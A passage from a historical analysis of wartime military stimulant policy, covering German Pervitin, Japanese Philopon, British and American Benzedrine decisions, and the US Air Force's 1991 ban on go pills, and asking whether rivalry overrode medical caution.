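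Leonardo Conti, the head of the Reich's civilian health administration, began campaigning against Pervitin in the first weeks of the war. In October 1939 he told the Ministry of Justice that growing tolerance to the drug could cripple whole sections of the population. In November he made it available only on prescription. Many pharmacists ignored the rule, and it did not apply to the armed forces.

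In February 1940 Conti wrote to the army's medical service about young soldiers who looked ill and worn out, and asked for its position on use, abuse and possible damage. The service replied nine days later that the armed forces had to be able to raise performance for a time or suppress fatigue, even if that required drugs. The army issued the April decree within two months, after a clear warning from the country's most senior health official.

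Experience in the field supported that warning. Doctors noticed that men took longer and longer to recover after using Pervitin and that frequent users got less from each dose. Some users had circulatory trouble, several had heart attacks, and a few died. Officers also reportedly took the tablets to stay up for late parties. The medical service told its doctors to prescribe more carefully.

On 1 July 1941, nine days after invading the Soviet Union, the German government brought Pervitin under the Opium Law, which regulated narcotics. It tightened the law on its main military stimulant at the start of its largest campaign, though no enemy had promised restraint.

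### Did the army abandon Pervitin?

Some accounts say that the army gave up the drug, or nearly did, after 1940. The encyclopedia article *Drug policy of Nazi Germany* says that the army sharply cut use that year because of serious side effects, especially withdrawal. But Ulrich reports that 10 million tablets went to the troops in 1941. Facts and Details' *History of Amphetamines and Methamphetamines* gives production figures for the later war years but doesn't trace them to an archive.

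| Period | Shipped to the forces | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 1940 | more than 35 million (Pervitin and Isophan) | no total; up to 833,000 a day at Temmler |
| 1941 | 10 million | about 7.5 million |
| 1942 | no figure | 9 million |
| 1943 | no figure | 9 million |
| 1944 | no figure | 8 million |

The figures for 1941 are hard to reconcile because they show more tablets shipped to the troops than were produced. Stocks left over from 1940 could explain the gap, as could Isophan, if the shipments included it and the production total did not. Either way, shipments fell by roughly 90%, from an average of nearly 9 million tablets a month in the spring and summer of 1940 to about 830,000 a month in 1941. At its peak rate, Temmler could have made the entire 1941 output in nine days.

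The German army cut back its use of Pervitin but did not abandon it. In January 1942, Soviet forces surrounded a group of 500 German soldiers, who tried to escape at night through waist-deep snow at minus 30 degrees. After six hours some began lying down, and their officers handed out Pervitin. The unit's doctor reported that within half an hour the men felt better and were marching in order again. The medical command received his report almost six months later and responded with new guidelines that barely differed from the old ones. According to the guidelines, two tablets would remove the need for sleep for three to eight hours, and two such doses would normally last 24 hours.

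Even a cautious doctor might accept using the drug in this kind of emergency, but some units used it well beyond such emergencies. Amusing Planet's *Pervitin* (2020) quotes Gerd Schmückle of the 7th Panzer Division, who recalled that by the fighting around Zhytomyr in November 1943 "we had all been dependent on it for a long time". One veteran's memory can't establish how common dependence was, but it is consistent with the conclusion of Peter Steinkamp, a historian of drug abuse in the German forces, that medical warnings had only a limited effect on the eastern front, where officers gave tablets to exhausted men on the march.

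In March 1944 Vice-Admiral Hellmuth Heye of the German navy asked for a stronger drug that would keep men fighting beyond the normal limit and also raise their self-esteem. The pharmacologist Gerhard Orzechowski produced a pill code-named D-IX, which contained 3 mg of Pervitin, 5 mg of cocaine and 5 mg of Eukodal, an opioid painkiller. The navy tested it on the crews of its smallest submarines. In his request, Heye was concerned with what German sailors would have to endure and did not mention any drugs Allied sailors were taking.

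### The dispute over *Blitzed*

Much of what English-speaking readers know about Pervitin comes from Ohler's book, and historians disagree about how far to trust it. Ian Kershaw, a leading biographer of Hitler, called it "a serious piece of scholarship" (quoted in the Perpetrator Studies Network's *Blitzed. Drugs in Nazi Germany*, 2016). A historian of medicine quoted in *Psychiatric Times* complained that Ohler relied too much on sensation and gave a false impression of what drugs meant under the Nazis. A favourable review in The New York Review of Books concluded that the book does not fundamentally change the history of the Third Reich.

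Some critics also objected that blaming drugs would excuse Hitler and the regime. The National WWII Museum's review, *A Long Bad Trip*, rejected that reading, pointing out that Ohler says Hitler's drug use does not lessen his guilt. This dispute has little bearing on army policy, and two other disagreements matter more here.

Sources disagree about how widely civilians used the drug. Ohler calls Pervitin the "people's drug" and says every pharmacy stocked it. German History in Documents and Images' *Drugs for the Wehrmacht (c. 1940)* says that only some pharmacies did and that civilian distribution was not widespread. Snelders and Pieters are closer to Ohler, calling the drug relatively ubiquitous, but they attribute its spread to users' own reasons for taking it. The later production figures favour a modest estimate. Nine million tablets a year for more than 80 million people is about one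 tablet a year for every nine people, including the army's share.

The other disagreement is about whether Pervitin won the campaign in France. Ohler links the drug closely to the plan of attack, which required armoured columns to cross the Ardennes hills in a few days with hardly any sleep. Steinkamp has said that Blitzkrieg "was founded on methamphetamine". The economic historian Adam Tooze acknowledges that troops received Pervitin but cautions against exaggerated claims about drug use, according to the Whoever Fights Monsters blog post *nazis on speed* (2007). There was no comparison group of tank crews who crossed the Ardennes without Pervitin, and German surprise and Allied mistakes also contributed to the result, so the victory is poor evidence of how large an advantage the drug gave.

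Ohler is most useful where he quotes dated papers and gives their archive references, as with Ranke's diary, Conti's letters and the April decree. His inferences about motive need more care. For example, he notes that Conti wrote to the army on the same day that Hitler heard the Ardennes plan, but nothing he quotes shows that either event affected the other.

### Japan

*Meth Mouth*, a dental review with a short history of the drug, recounts that Japanese chemists first made methamphetamine in 1893 and crystallised it in 1919. Japan therefore had its own source of the drug, independent of Germany. During the Second World War, its forces issued the drug under the brand name Philopon, including to kamikaze pilots. Commanders no longer had to consider dependence or long-term illness in pilots they sent on suicide missions.

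The harm came later, largely to people who had never been issued the drug as soldiers. Methamphetamine abuse became an epidemic among Japanese civilians after the surrender, and Japan passed a Stimulants Control Law in 1951. *Ritual to relief*, a review of the ethics of psychoactive drugs, notes a link between amphetamines and Japanese crime syndicates. An army that counted only its own casualties would have missed most of this harm. The accounts of Philopon contain much less detail about how Japanese officials reached their decision than the German papers do about Pervitin, so they can't support a firm conclusion about the role of rivalry.

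### Why Germany went first and then tightened its rules

Germany had a safety norm under the broad definition used here, which includes medical warnings. Ranke had warned about addiction before the war, and Conti repeated the warning to the army in February 1940. The army had no rule for the decree to repeal, and the prescription requirement covered only civilians.

None of the German papers that Ohler quotes mentions British or French stimulants or shows fear of an enemy's drug. Ranke and the corps doctors wrote about tired men and results in Poland. Other papers might show such a fear, and one place to look is the Bundesarchiv's *Forschungsberichte*, a file of Ranke's official papers from 1939 to 1943. On present evidence, though, the German decision fails the second question of the test for an enhancement race.

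This is still a case of the pressure to win overriding medical caution. Germany had 135 divisions and 2,439 tanks against its opponents' 151 divisions and 4,204 tanks. Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, warned that time favoured the other side. Germany therefore needed a quick victory, and a drug that kept columns moving looked like an easy way to help. In the drug game, Germany was after *b*, the advantage from being the only side to issue the drug, so an assurance that France was abstaining would not have changed its mind. User demand and Temmler's marketing had also brought the tablets into the ranks before the generals decided anything, so the army might well have ended up with a Pervitin problem even without the decree.

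The tightening is harder to explain because several causes favored it. The campaign in France was over, so the army had less need for the drug. Nazi ideology condemned drug use as weakness. Army doctors were also seeing that soldiers who stayed awake on Pervitin might be of little use for some time afterwards.

Conti appealed to strength in war, telling Germans that rejecting drugs would increase the nation's capacity for resistance. Rivalry can therefore give a country a reason for restraint when the harm falls on its own soldiers and workers, as the drug game predicts for a large *h*. Such restraint need not involve any concern for the people harmed. The same regime sent addicted soldiers to institutions where they could face forced sterilisation or death. Ulrich suggests that if it treated men whom the war had addicted more leniently than alcoholics, this was probably because the armed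 forces feared claims for damages.

The restrictions only partly worked. The narcotics law did not stop the German army from obtaining millions of tablets in 1941, and the 1942 guidelines barely changed the dose. British and American officials learned of the German tablets during the war and had to decide whether to treat them as a threat to match or as a warning.

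## Allied wartime records: the same enemy, different rules

Britain is a better test of how rivalry affected policy than Germany, because its navy, army and air force faced the same enemy and took advice from many of the same scientists. The heads of all three services discussed stimulants in September 1940, after reports of German use. The Royal Navy approved Benzedrine in September 1941, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) barred pilots from taking it on duty until November 1942. If the German reports had decided British policy, the services would probably have changed their rules at about the same time.

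British servicemen already knew the drug from civilian life. Medical journals reported from 1936 that it helped people with narcolepsy and could raise confidence, but made some users irritable and sleepless. The *Daily Express* praised its "magical effects" but later raised alarm about uncontrolled use. In January 1939 the government put the tablets on the Poisons List, and buyers then needed a prescription or had to sign a register.

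### The RAF's three-year ban

*The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate* (Pugh, 2016) traces the RAF's decision through Air Ministry files that begin on 30 August 1939, two days before Germany invaded Poland. Group Captain Robert Saundby, responsible for the RAF's operational requirements, asked its medical branch whether a "harmless stimulant" could keep crews working for abnormally long periods without rest. British officials did not yet know of German military stimulant use, so Saundby can't have been responding to it.

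The medical branch could answer quickly because the Flying Personnel Research Committee, a new body of officers and civilian scientists, was already studying fatigue. One of its researchers, E. A. Carmichael, had looked into suitable drugs. The branch replied that Benzedrine was probably the most powerful of them for keeping people awake, but that reactions to it varied. Saundby was interested but wanted to avoid the word "drug" in case the enemy used it for propaganda.

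On 28 September the RAF's medical director told the senior doctor of every command never to issue Benzedrine to pilots on duty, because even small amounts could cause "alarming symptoms" in susceptible people. In January 1940 one medical officer objected that the drug could help on long flights. Air Commodore H. E. Whittingham, who later ran the medical branch, answered that "drugging against fatigue is to burn the candle at both ends" and wanted thorough tests in a decompression chamber first.

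News of Germany's Pervitin reached Britain that summer. On 5 September 1940, Edward Mellanby, who ran the government-funded Medical Research Council and chaired the RAF's research committee, wrote that British scientists would "have to think twice" before recommending such drugs for troops. Later that month the Council sent a memorandum to the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, and the Chiefs of Staff discussed and supported it on 27 September. The Council accepted that Benzedrine could help in an emergency, but warned that continuous use would be useless at best and might do serious harm. Its choice of an intelligence committee suggests that German use had prompted the memorandum. The RAF responded with more testing and kept its ban.

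By May 1941 the research committee had enough results to ask Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist and an authority on fatigue, for a summary. Bartlett concluded that Benzedrine helped to stop performance from declining but did not raise it, which made it a restorative drug. He thought users might come to rely on it more than on their own resources, though he did not expect them to crave it. He advised against regular use and wanted doctors to control the supply wherever possible. He also recommended that each user have a ground test beforehand and proper rest afterwards.

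Roland Winfield, an RAF doctor who flew with the crews he studied, then tested Benzedrine on Coastal Command's long sea patrols. He thought its use was justified to keep selected pilots awake and help gunners concentrate. He also found that the drug was popular and that some airmen had begun taking it secretly. A junior officer proposed a Benzedrine chocolate bar for crews who came down in the sea. The committee discussed Winfield's recommendations in August 1941, but the RAF still didn't approve the drug.

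The RAF was still resisting Benzedrine in July 1942, when Air Chief Marshal Wilfrid Freeman, Vice Chief of the Air Staff, explained its position to the prime minister's office. He argued that crews often flew several times in two or three days, so they could not count on resting after a dose, and the drug would only "whip the tired horse". He also said that testing every pilot's reaction would badly strain the medical branch, and he feared that pilots who took the drug regularly would break down sooner. Freeman held this position even though the enemy used stimulants, the Navy had approved Benzedrine ten months earlier, and the Army accepted limited use.

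Two reports changed the RAF's position within four months. The first was advice to the Army that nobody who had to make important decisions should take Benzedrine. The RAF's committee took this to rule out pilots and navigators, but Whittingham saw that other crew members, especially gunners, could still use the drug. The committee recommended it for them in early September.

The second, Winfield's report on 20 bomber sorties, arrived later that month. He had seen that crews were tense before the raid, excited over the target and relieved on the way home, when they were tired and inclined to drop their guard. The caffeine tablets that Bomber Command had used since the start of the war often had little effect. Winfield recommended Benzedrine for the whole crew, pilots included, and thought a man could safely take it on every operation of a six-month tour. Anyone who then couldn't sleep, he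 thought, could take a smaller dose next time or a little barbiturate after landing.

Whittingham recommended approval in October. The Air Council agreed, and in November the committee recorded that aircrew could take the drug "under skilled medical supervision". The Council also asked for further trials to check Winfield's findings. This was sensible, because he had studied only twenty sorties and knew who had taken the drug, so his expectations could have influenced his observations.

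Bomber Command was also under great strain by then. To save on training, its heavy bombers had flown without a second pilot since April 1942. In No. 3 Group, where Winfield ran the next trials, heavy losses had left squadrons with inexperienced crews, who were lost in turn. Pugh suggests that this strain may have helped the RAF overcome its remaining doubts. That operational pressure would have existed whether or not German crews took Pervitin.

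The Air Ministry's June 1943 pamphlet for aircrew was more cautious than Winfield. It warned that a man on Benzedrine could feel "on top of things" while making all sorts of mistakes, and advised that sleep and diet did more against fatigue than any tablet.

### Why 1941 is the wrong date

Air Ministry files show that the RAF was asking about stimulants before the war began. They also contradict the date in popular accounts, which often say that the RAF approved Benzedrine in 1941 in answer to Germany. Genetic Literacy Project's *How Nazi Germany pioneered the use of performance enhancing drugs in WWII* (2019) says that British agents found Pervitin in a downed German aircraft, and that officials then planned to give Allied soldiers a similar chemical advantage. Legion Magazine also says that the British air force followed the Navy within a few months.

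The confusion probably has several sources. The Navy did approve the drug in 1941, and that August the RAF was planning to put it in survival kits. Britain's armed forces had ordered 3 million tablets by March 1942. Durham writes in *Benzedrine Sulphate used in War Operations* that the manufacturer, Smith, Kline and French, was sending large quantities to the RAF by early 1942. An air force can buy tablets for trials and emergencies while forbidding its pilots to take them on duty.

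The RAF kept its ban for more than two years after learning of Pervitin. The wrong date hides this delay and makes approval look like a quick response to the German victories of 1940.

### What happened on the squadrons

Freeman had predicted that the medical branch would struggle to test every pilot, and he seems to have been right. Some medical officers looked after as many as 2,000 people. Pugh found no airman's account of a ground test, and replies to his questionnaire for veterans indicated that none took place. Few men replied, and they did so about 70 years later, so a few squadrons may have done the tests. But the RAF appears to have approved the drug on condition of tests that most of its doctors had no time to carry out.

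Medical supervision also varied. Miles Tripp, a bomb-aimer with 218 Squadron, recalled that a man could simply ask for one or two "wakey-wakey" pills after any briefing. Other crews got clear instructions on when to take them. Airmen seem to have kept the right to refuse, and several remembered the choice as entirely their own. One man took a tablet on every trip because his doctor recommended it, others saved them for the longest flights, and a few wanted nothing to do with them. Some who took the drug complained of headaches or lay awake after landing, and one navigator described a "hangover" the next day. There was also talk of keeping tablets for short leave.

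Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Martin Francis wrote that Benzedrine became virtually addictive for many flyers, whereas Michael Gibson and Michael Harrison said the RAF never used it widely. Pugh thinks the addiction claim goes well beyond the evidence. He could not find figures for the RAF's total consumption, so nobody can say how many airmen took the drug or how often.

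### The Royal Navy approves early and refuses to relax

German use had more influence on the Navy. In *‘Not … like a rum-ration’*, Pugh (2017) concludes that it helped encourage the service's interest in amphetamine. In November 1940, some weeks after the Chiefs of Staff discussion, Mellanby wrote to the Navy's medical head, Percival Nicholls, about the drug's potential in war. Nicholls thought the subject "bristled with difficulties", but the Navy agreed to trials.

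In brief trials at Aberdeen and Scapa Flow in March 1941, the researcher Norman Mackworth tested Benzedrine on naval personnel. Sailors did no more physical work on the drug, though most felt better while working, and officers said it helped them through long spells of duty. Bartlett drew on these results in the May 1941 paper he wrote for the RAF. The Navy issued that paper word for word in September as part of a confidential handbook, C.B.3062, while the RAF waited another 14 months.

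The handbook set strict rules for Benzedrine. Sailors could take it during an abnormally strenuous period of no more than 8 to 12 hours, or at the end of an ordeal lasting 48 hours. They could take up to 10 mg in 12 hours, at most once a week, and had to take a test dose beforehand and rest afterwards. The Admiralty, which ran the Navy, also restricted the drug to ships with a medical officer.

The Navy had never banned Benzedrine. Before these rules, its doctors could already give the drug on their own judgement, and at least one did. During the pursuit of the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, the surgeon of HMS *Norfolk* gave Benzedrine from his private stock to the admiral, the captain and several others, who had slept for about 30 minutes in five days. Like the German decree of April 1940, the handbook approved a stimulant and limited its use, but the Navy's limits were much tighter.

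In the summer of 1942 the Admiralty told Churchill that it knew of no operational use of Benzedrine under the handbook, except in a few cases of seasickness. It also reported that the Germans were cutting back after using stimulants indiscriminately. It still thought Benzedrine would be useful if "properly handled", and that the handbook was probably too cautious. If naval officials had wanted the drug mainly to match the Germans, news of the German cutback should have reduced their interest.

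Some naval advisers wanted looser rules. In November 1942 Captain Richard Oliver-Bellasis worried that the Navy was missing a valuable aid. The naval doctor Macdonald Critchley sailed with Arctic convoys early in 1943 and saw possible uses for the drug on long watches, but he found a "fairly widespread mistrust" of it among the crews, mainly because of its expected after-effects. That June the Navy's own research committee recommended allowing it on small craft without a doctor. The Admiralty never made the change, and in 1946 it reissued the handbook unaltered. This may reflect weak demand as much as principle, since an earlier report had found little enthusiasm for the drug among small-craft crews.

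The Navy was less cautious about giving amphetamine to shipwreck survivors. A medical committee recommended it for lifeboats partly because it would lift survivors' mood, but admitted that it had no direct experimental evidence. The supplier noted that the law required the word "poison" on the container, and the Admiralty took responsibility for leaving it off. Pugh suggests that officials did not want to spoil the tablets' encouraging effect. The Navy did set aside a safety norm here, but it did so to help survivors, not in response to German policy.

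### The Army's rules, and why the services differed

The Army's decision is harder to date. Kamieński (2023), in *Intoxicants in Warfare*, places its approval after the RAF's. According to Pugh, however, Army policy already allowed cautious use in August 1942, when the RAF still had its ban. Army instructions dated 23 December 1942 may explain Kamieński's later date. They allowed 5 to 10 mg every five or six hours, up to 20 mg a day, when troops had slept very little for several days. According to Durham, the instructions were meant for exhausted infantry, drivers and dispatch riders, and left the decision to the unit's medical officer.

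| | Royal Navy | Army | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | September 1941 | By August 1942 | November 1942 |
| Intended users | Mainly officers and skilled specialists | Exhausted infantry, drivers, dispatch riders | All aircrew |
| Limit | 10 mg in 12 hours, once a week | 20 mg a day | Official advice against regular use |
| Decision-makers | Encouraged | Restricted | Allowed |
| Control | Medical officer or captain | Medical officer | Medical officer |

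The services disagreed most sharply about people in command. The Navy thought the drug was especially valuable for officers because a whole ship depended on their alertness. The Army's advisers thought a man with important decisions to make should not take 10 mg, and should take 5 mg only if he had used the drug before without ill effects.

Pugh attributes much of the variation to how each service fought. Ships carried doctors and could be in action for days without relief, which helps to explain the Navy's early approval. But a captain who reacted badly could endanger hundreds of people, while a bomber pilot endangered one small crew. Bomber crews also knew roughly when they would land and be able to sleep, but sailors and soldiers often did not. That last argument is less secure because Freeman had used the bombers' timetable to argue the opposite. The crews needed rest as much in November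 1942 as they had in July, but the RAF had changed how much weight it gave that need.

### Wakefulness or aggression?

Historians also disagree about why Britain and the United States wanted amphetamine. Rasmussen (2011), in *Medical science and the military*, argues that scientific tests never gave solid grounds for approving it and came too late to decide the matter. He thinks the military adopted the drug because it raised morale and made troops more confident and aggressive. Pugh replies that the RAF wanted it for the narrower purpose of keeping crews awake.

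Winfield's bomber trials provide the most vivid evidence for Rasmussen's view. Durham recounts that on one flight a pilot on Benzedrine suddenly dropped below the clouds into heavy anti-aircraft fire and scored a direct hit. Durham says Winfield recommended the drug for every mission because of the determination and aggression it gave. Bartlett had also found that most people who took it would be inclined to try harder.

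Pugh points out that Freeman and Bartlett worried about what regular use would do to an airman's inner reserves, and that the 1943 pamphlet treated confidence as a danger. Winfield's advice on timing also focused on the flight home, after the attack. At least one squadron told its men to take the tablets about half an hour before reaching the target. Since amphetamine takes 45 to 60 minutes to act, they would have felt it only after turning for home, too late for it to make them bolder during the attack.

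The veterans' memories support Pugh less strongly. Nearly all of them described the drug as a way to stay awake, but Pugh acknowledges that people recall emotions poorly and that some may have avoided words like "euphoria" because they suggest recreational use. One interviewer asked a veteran about "those funny tablets", which was unlikely to encourage a frank answer. The RAF had also taught its crews to think of Benzedrine as a way to stay awake.

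Pugh has the better case on the RAF, because the claim that tests came too late doesn't fit its three years of testing before approval. Rasmussen's view fits the Army better, as Pugh partly accepts. Pugh (2017) writes in *Amphetamines and the Second World War* that the Army was short of men, worried about morale, and turned to a drug that kept soldiers awake and made them feel better. However, the Army's written instructions warned doctors not to use Benzedrine for its effect on mood.

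The best-known Army example is the attack at El Alamein in October 1942. General Bernard Montgomery distributed 100,000 tablets for it, according to History News Network's *Why Have Military Historians Ignored Drug Use in the Military?* If they were the usual 5 mg tablets, they were enough for 25,000 men for one day at the Army's maximum dose, or 5,000 men for five days. Montgomery had nearly 200,000 men, so most would have fought without a full day's supply.

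In the drug game, staying awake on the flight home counts mainly toward *a*, the benefit that doesn't depend on having a rival, although alert gunners also helped against German fighters. Aggression over the target counts toward *b*, the advantage over an enemy. The British would have had both reasons to issue Benzedrine even if Germany had never used Pervitin.

### What American intelligence reported

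In August 1942, the US War Department's bulletin on enemy methods, *Tactical and Technical Trends*, published *Stimulants for Members of the German Luftwaffe*. The report described the 3 mg Pervitin tablets that German airmen were taking, compared the drug to Benzedrine, and added that the British found Benzedrine helpful against fatigue.

A second article, *Memorandum on the Use of Benzedrine and Methedrine in War* (Tactical and Technical Trends, 5 November 1942), was much less encouraging. It reported that German accounts had been enthusiastic in the second half of 1941, but that warnings appeared towards the end of that year, and by early 1942 the reports were "definitely against their use except under rigid control". The bulletin was somewhat out of date, since Germany had brought Pervitin under its narcotics law in July 1941.

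The rest of the article set out the conclusions of British medical authorities, under the same title as a memorandum that the Army's advisers in London had written that summer. They concluded that Benzedrine should be reserved for emergencies likely to end within 12 hours, controlled by a medical officer, and never handed out indiscriminately to large bodies of troops. They also said that anyone whose duties involved difficult decisions should test his reaction to it beforehand. American officers who read the bulletin therefore learned about the British safeguards on the same page as the enemy's second thoughts about the drug.

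It also appeared the same month the RAF lifted its ban. Churchill's office had heard about the German cutbacks that summer. Britain loosened its strictest rule just as the Allies came to believe that Germany was tightening its own rules, the reverse of what an enhancement race would produce.

### How the United States adopted amphetamine

American research began before the country entered the war. Lewis Barger, a US Army historian writing in The AMEDD Historian (2015), says that the National Research Council chose the physiologist Andrew Ivy to lead its work on fatigue. Ivy had co-written a review of the literature on Benzedrine, published in January 1941, which judged the drug safe. He had also experimented informally on himself. A council of the American Medical Association had been warier, advising in 1939 against taking amphetamine to stay awake.

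Harvard's Fatigue Laboratory compared amphetamine, methamphetamine and caffeine, and found that only caffeine definitely increased the amount of work people did. None of the three looked likely to speed recovery. In later tests at simulated high altitude, caffeine worsened flyers' fine movements, while amphetamine could briefly delay an exhausted soldier's need for sleep. Ivy eventually recommended amphetamine for emergencies in which tired men could not rest. He chose it over caffeine largely because of caffeine's side effects at altitude.

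Ivy also proposed that the decision to issue the drug should be tactical, not medical. That would have removed a protection that all three British services kept. The manufacturer took up the same idea in an advertisement for Army doctors, which described a "tactical rather than a therapeutic use". The company also offered flight surgeons a coupon for a free inhaler. It was clearly trying to win over military doctors, but that doesn't show that marketing decided Army policy.

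Barger writes that, with Britain, Germany and Japan already supplying stimulants, denying American soldiers the same chemical advantages "seemed downright un-American". This is the clearest statement that the United States adopted the drug to keep up with other countries, but it is a historian's description of the mood, written 70 years later, and Barger quotes no wartime official who gave that reason. He also mentions "both ally and enemy", and the American bulletins confirm at least the ally's influence.

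Legion Magazine quotes a claim that the United States never officially sanctioned stimulants during the war, but according to Barger's history, the Army provided tablets to ground troops and inhalers to aviators. Time magazine reported that the office of the Air Surgeon, the head of the air forces' medical service, considered Benzedrine the best drug for postponing sleep when sleep would endanger a mission.

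### How many tablets?

By 1942 American bomber crews had Benzedrine in their emergency kits, according to Kamieński. In 1943 the Army supplied six-tablet packets for individual soldiers. Marines took the drug at Tarawa that November, and paratroopers took it during the Normandy landings in June 1944.

Estimates of total American use differ by a factor of about seven. The averages below assume that 16 million Americans served during the war.

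| Source | American tablets | Average per person who served |
|---|---|---|
| Durham | About 72 million | 4 or 5 |
| WHYY | 200 million | 12 or 13 |
| Kamieński | 250–500 million | 16–31 |

Kamieński notes that a precise figure would depend on the price the government paid, which is unknown. WHYY's *For every war, an abused drug* attributes the middle estimate to the researcher Bergen-Cico. Even the highest figure averages less than one tablet a month over a war of nearly four years, but use was uneven. Kamieński says about 15% of American servicemen took the drug regularly. One veteran of the fighting in Europe wrote to HistoryNet that he couldn't recall any drugs in battle.

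The usual British figure is 72 million tablets, which Kamieński counts as tablets used and Pugh describes as an estimate of tablets purchased. The difference matters because many of the tablets probably sat unused in lifeboats. About 28 million were for naval and merchant ships, mainly for survival at sea, and the Navy took until mid-1944 to find a suitable waterproof container and issue the drug widely for that purpose.

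### Did Soviet forces abstain?

Legion Magazine says Soviet troops did not use amphetamine. If that is right, the largest army fighting Germany did without a drug that its enemy and its main allies all issued. Kamieński does not mention Soviet amphetamine use, though he does mention the vodka ration, which returned in late 1941, and a report that some soldiers fought in Hungary under the influence of a hallucinogenic mushroom. Pugh also omits the Soviet Union from his list of countries whose forces took the drug.

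This is weak evidence, because historians who work mainly from British, American and German files could easily miss Soviet use. Even if Soviet forces did abstain, that may have been because Soviet factories did not make the drug or army doctors never considered it. Abstinence would count as unilateral restraint only if Soviet officials had considered stimulants and rejected them, and none of these accounts describes such a decision.

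### The four questions applied

The RAF's ban was a clear safety norm, and RAF leaders knew of German use from 1940. Nothing in the files suggests that German use led them to lift the ban. They cited Winfield's sorties and the danger of the flight home, and they had kept the ban while German stimulants looked most impressive. So the RAF case fails on the third question. On the fourth, airmen seem to have kept their right to refuse, but the ground test was apparently written into the rules and not carried out.

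The Navy's case comes closest to an enhancement race, since German use helped to interest it in the drug. But the Navy had no ban to lift, and its handbook put new limits on a drug that ships' doctors could already prescribe. So German use may have encouraged adoption, but it didn't loosen the rules. The Navy's reasons are less certain than the RAF's, because Mackworth's report is missing from the archives and some naval medical files remain closed.

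The evidence that competition overrode safety is even weaker for the Army. Durham writes that the War Office learned of the millions of tablets Germany had used in 1940, and that Britain and the United States responded with their own field tests. This is evidence that the enemy's example prompted research, but not that commanders relaxed an earlier Army rule. The instructions of December 1942 kept doctors in charge.

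American officials went against the American Medical Association's 1939 advice, which counts as a safety norm in the broad sense. They certainly knew about Pervitin by August 1942, but Barger's remark is the only direct evidence that this knowledge led them to disregard the advice. A race is therefore unproven in the American case, whereas the RAF's files are complete enough to count as evidence against one.

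Pugh says that "we can begin to see a global psychoactive arms race" in this period, because so many countries' forces used amphetamines. The phrase describes the drugs' spread better than the decisions in his own archival papers. Those papers show that British scientists shared results across the services, and Pugh notes that Britain also exchanged research with its Dominions and the United States. Amphetamine may have spread among the Allies more through this cooperation than through fear of Germany, and the safety rules often spread with it.

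## Orders and regulations since 1945: approval, ban and return

The US Air Force allowed some of its pilots to take amphetamine from 1960, banned the drug after the Gulf War of 1991 and brought it back about five years later. Reversals like these are useful evidence because somebody had to justify each one. The timing also matters because the ban followed a victory, and the pills returned after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the United States had no rival of comparable strength.

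### Approval during the Cold War

Little is known about the 1950s. Cornum and colleagues wrote that amphetamine was possibly available during the Korean War, but that the Air Force did not approve it until 1960. Shanker and Duenwald reported in the New York Times (*Bombing Error in Afghanistan Puts a Spotlight on Pilots' Pills*, 2003) that American pilots were already getting the drug for ocean crossings in the 1950s. If so, official approval came after use had begun, as it had in the German army.

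Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, approved limited use in 1960, and Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, followed in 1962. Cornum and colleagues explain Tactical Air Command's policy without mentioning Soviet drugs. A pilot alone in a fighter had nobody to take over on a long patrol or an overseas deployment. One F-15 pilot recalled a whole flight diverting to England on the way to Germany because some of the pilots could not stay awake. However, Cornum and colleagues don't quote the original orders, which might contain other reasons. A race with the Soviet Union is more plausible in this period than at any later point, because the Cold War was at its height.

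Strategic Air Command's later policy is evidence against a stimulant race with the Soviet Union. The command had stopped using stimulants altogether by the Gulf War, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996), an Air Force appendix. It was the command most directly responsible for deterring the Soviet Union, and if its generals had adopted stimulants for fear that Soviet pilots were using them, they would probably have been slow to give them up. The appendix gives no date or reason for the change. Heavy bombers carry more than one pilot, so the crews may have needed stimulants less.

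In Vietnam, control over the drug was often weak. Cornum and colleagues found almost no written records and relied on interviews. Lance McElhiney, who flew Army helicopter gunships, said that some kind of "upper" was available "like candy", with essentially no control over dose or frequency. The Air Force's limits did not apply to Army pilots, so his account is not evidence that anyone broke them. Paco Geisler, an Air Force pilot, took amphetamine in Vietnam and again during the 1989 invasion of Panama. He remembered feeling nervous and "wired" the first time but not the second, and Cornum and colleagues attributed the difference to the small, medically controlled doses used in Panama.

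By 1991 Tactical Air Command had a fairly strict programme, set out in a supplement to the Air Force's medical regulations. All its aircrew took trial doses of 5 mg of dextroamphetamine and 30 mg of the sedative temazepam on the ground. According to the appendix, nobody had reported problems with either kind of drug since the 1960s, but nobody had formally collected data, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

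Some Air Force doctors chose not to issue stimulants even during the Gulf War. At one location, flight surgeons for slower, multi-crew aircraft considered go pills for long night flights. They decided that the risks, particularly habituation, outweighed the benefits, according to a report released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1996).

### The ban of 1991

General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, ended the use of in-flight medication in a message to the whole service. Twelve years later, he told Shanker and Duenwald that the decision was "entirely subjective" and had no science behind it. He said of go pills that "Jedi Knights don't need them." He had flown fighters for 37 years and had always thrown his own pills away, as had most of the pilots he knew.

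The Air Force told Bonné, a journalist writing for msnbc.com in January 2003, that it had suspended the pills because combat was over and missions had returned to normal. Bonné also reported that flight surgeons had found some pilots exceeding their doses during the war and taking the pills as a regular part of flying.

Cornum and colleagues, who opposed the ban, had to guess at the reasons for it. They suggested that policymakers knew little about low doses and feared addiction, and that some thought chemical help was immoral. They also suspected that leaders feared bad press, since issuing amphetamine during a national campaign against drugs could make the Air Force look hypocritical. One remedy they proposed was classifying the programme, which would have spared the Air Force embarrassment but also shielded it from outside scrutiny.

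McPeak gave the order, so his own account is the best evidence of why the pills were banned, even if the joke about Jedi Knights makes the decision sound more casual than it was. His account is compatible with the official explanation, since a chief of staff who disliked the pills would have found them much easier to ban once nobody was flying combat patrols through the night. Neither explanation involves a foreign air force. *What Would Yoda Do?*, a commentary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, mocked McPeak for putting a subjective judgement above the evidence. The criticism is fair, but the Air Force had also permitted the drug for thirty years without collecting any formal data.

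The ban was a case of unilateral restraint, because the United States asked no other country for anything in return. The United States also gave up little, because Iraq had just lost and the pilots had gone back to ordinary flying.

### Dating the ban and the return

Accounts disagree about when the ban began and ended. Military and press sources give dates, as does a health-law professor's article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public.

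| Source | Ban begins | Ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cornum and colleagues (1997) | March 1991 | Still in force |
| Shanker and Duenwald (2003) | 1992 | 1996 |
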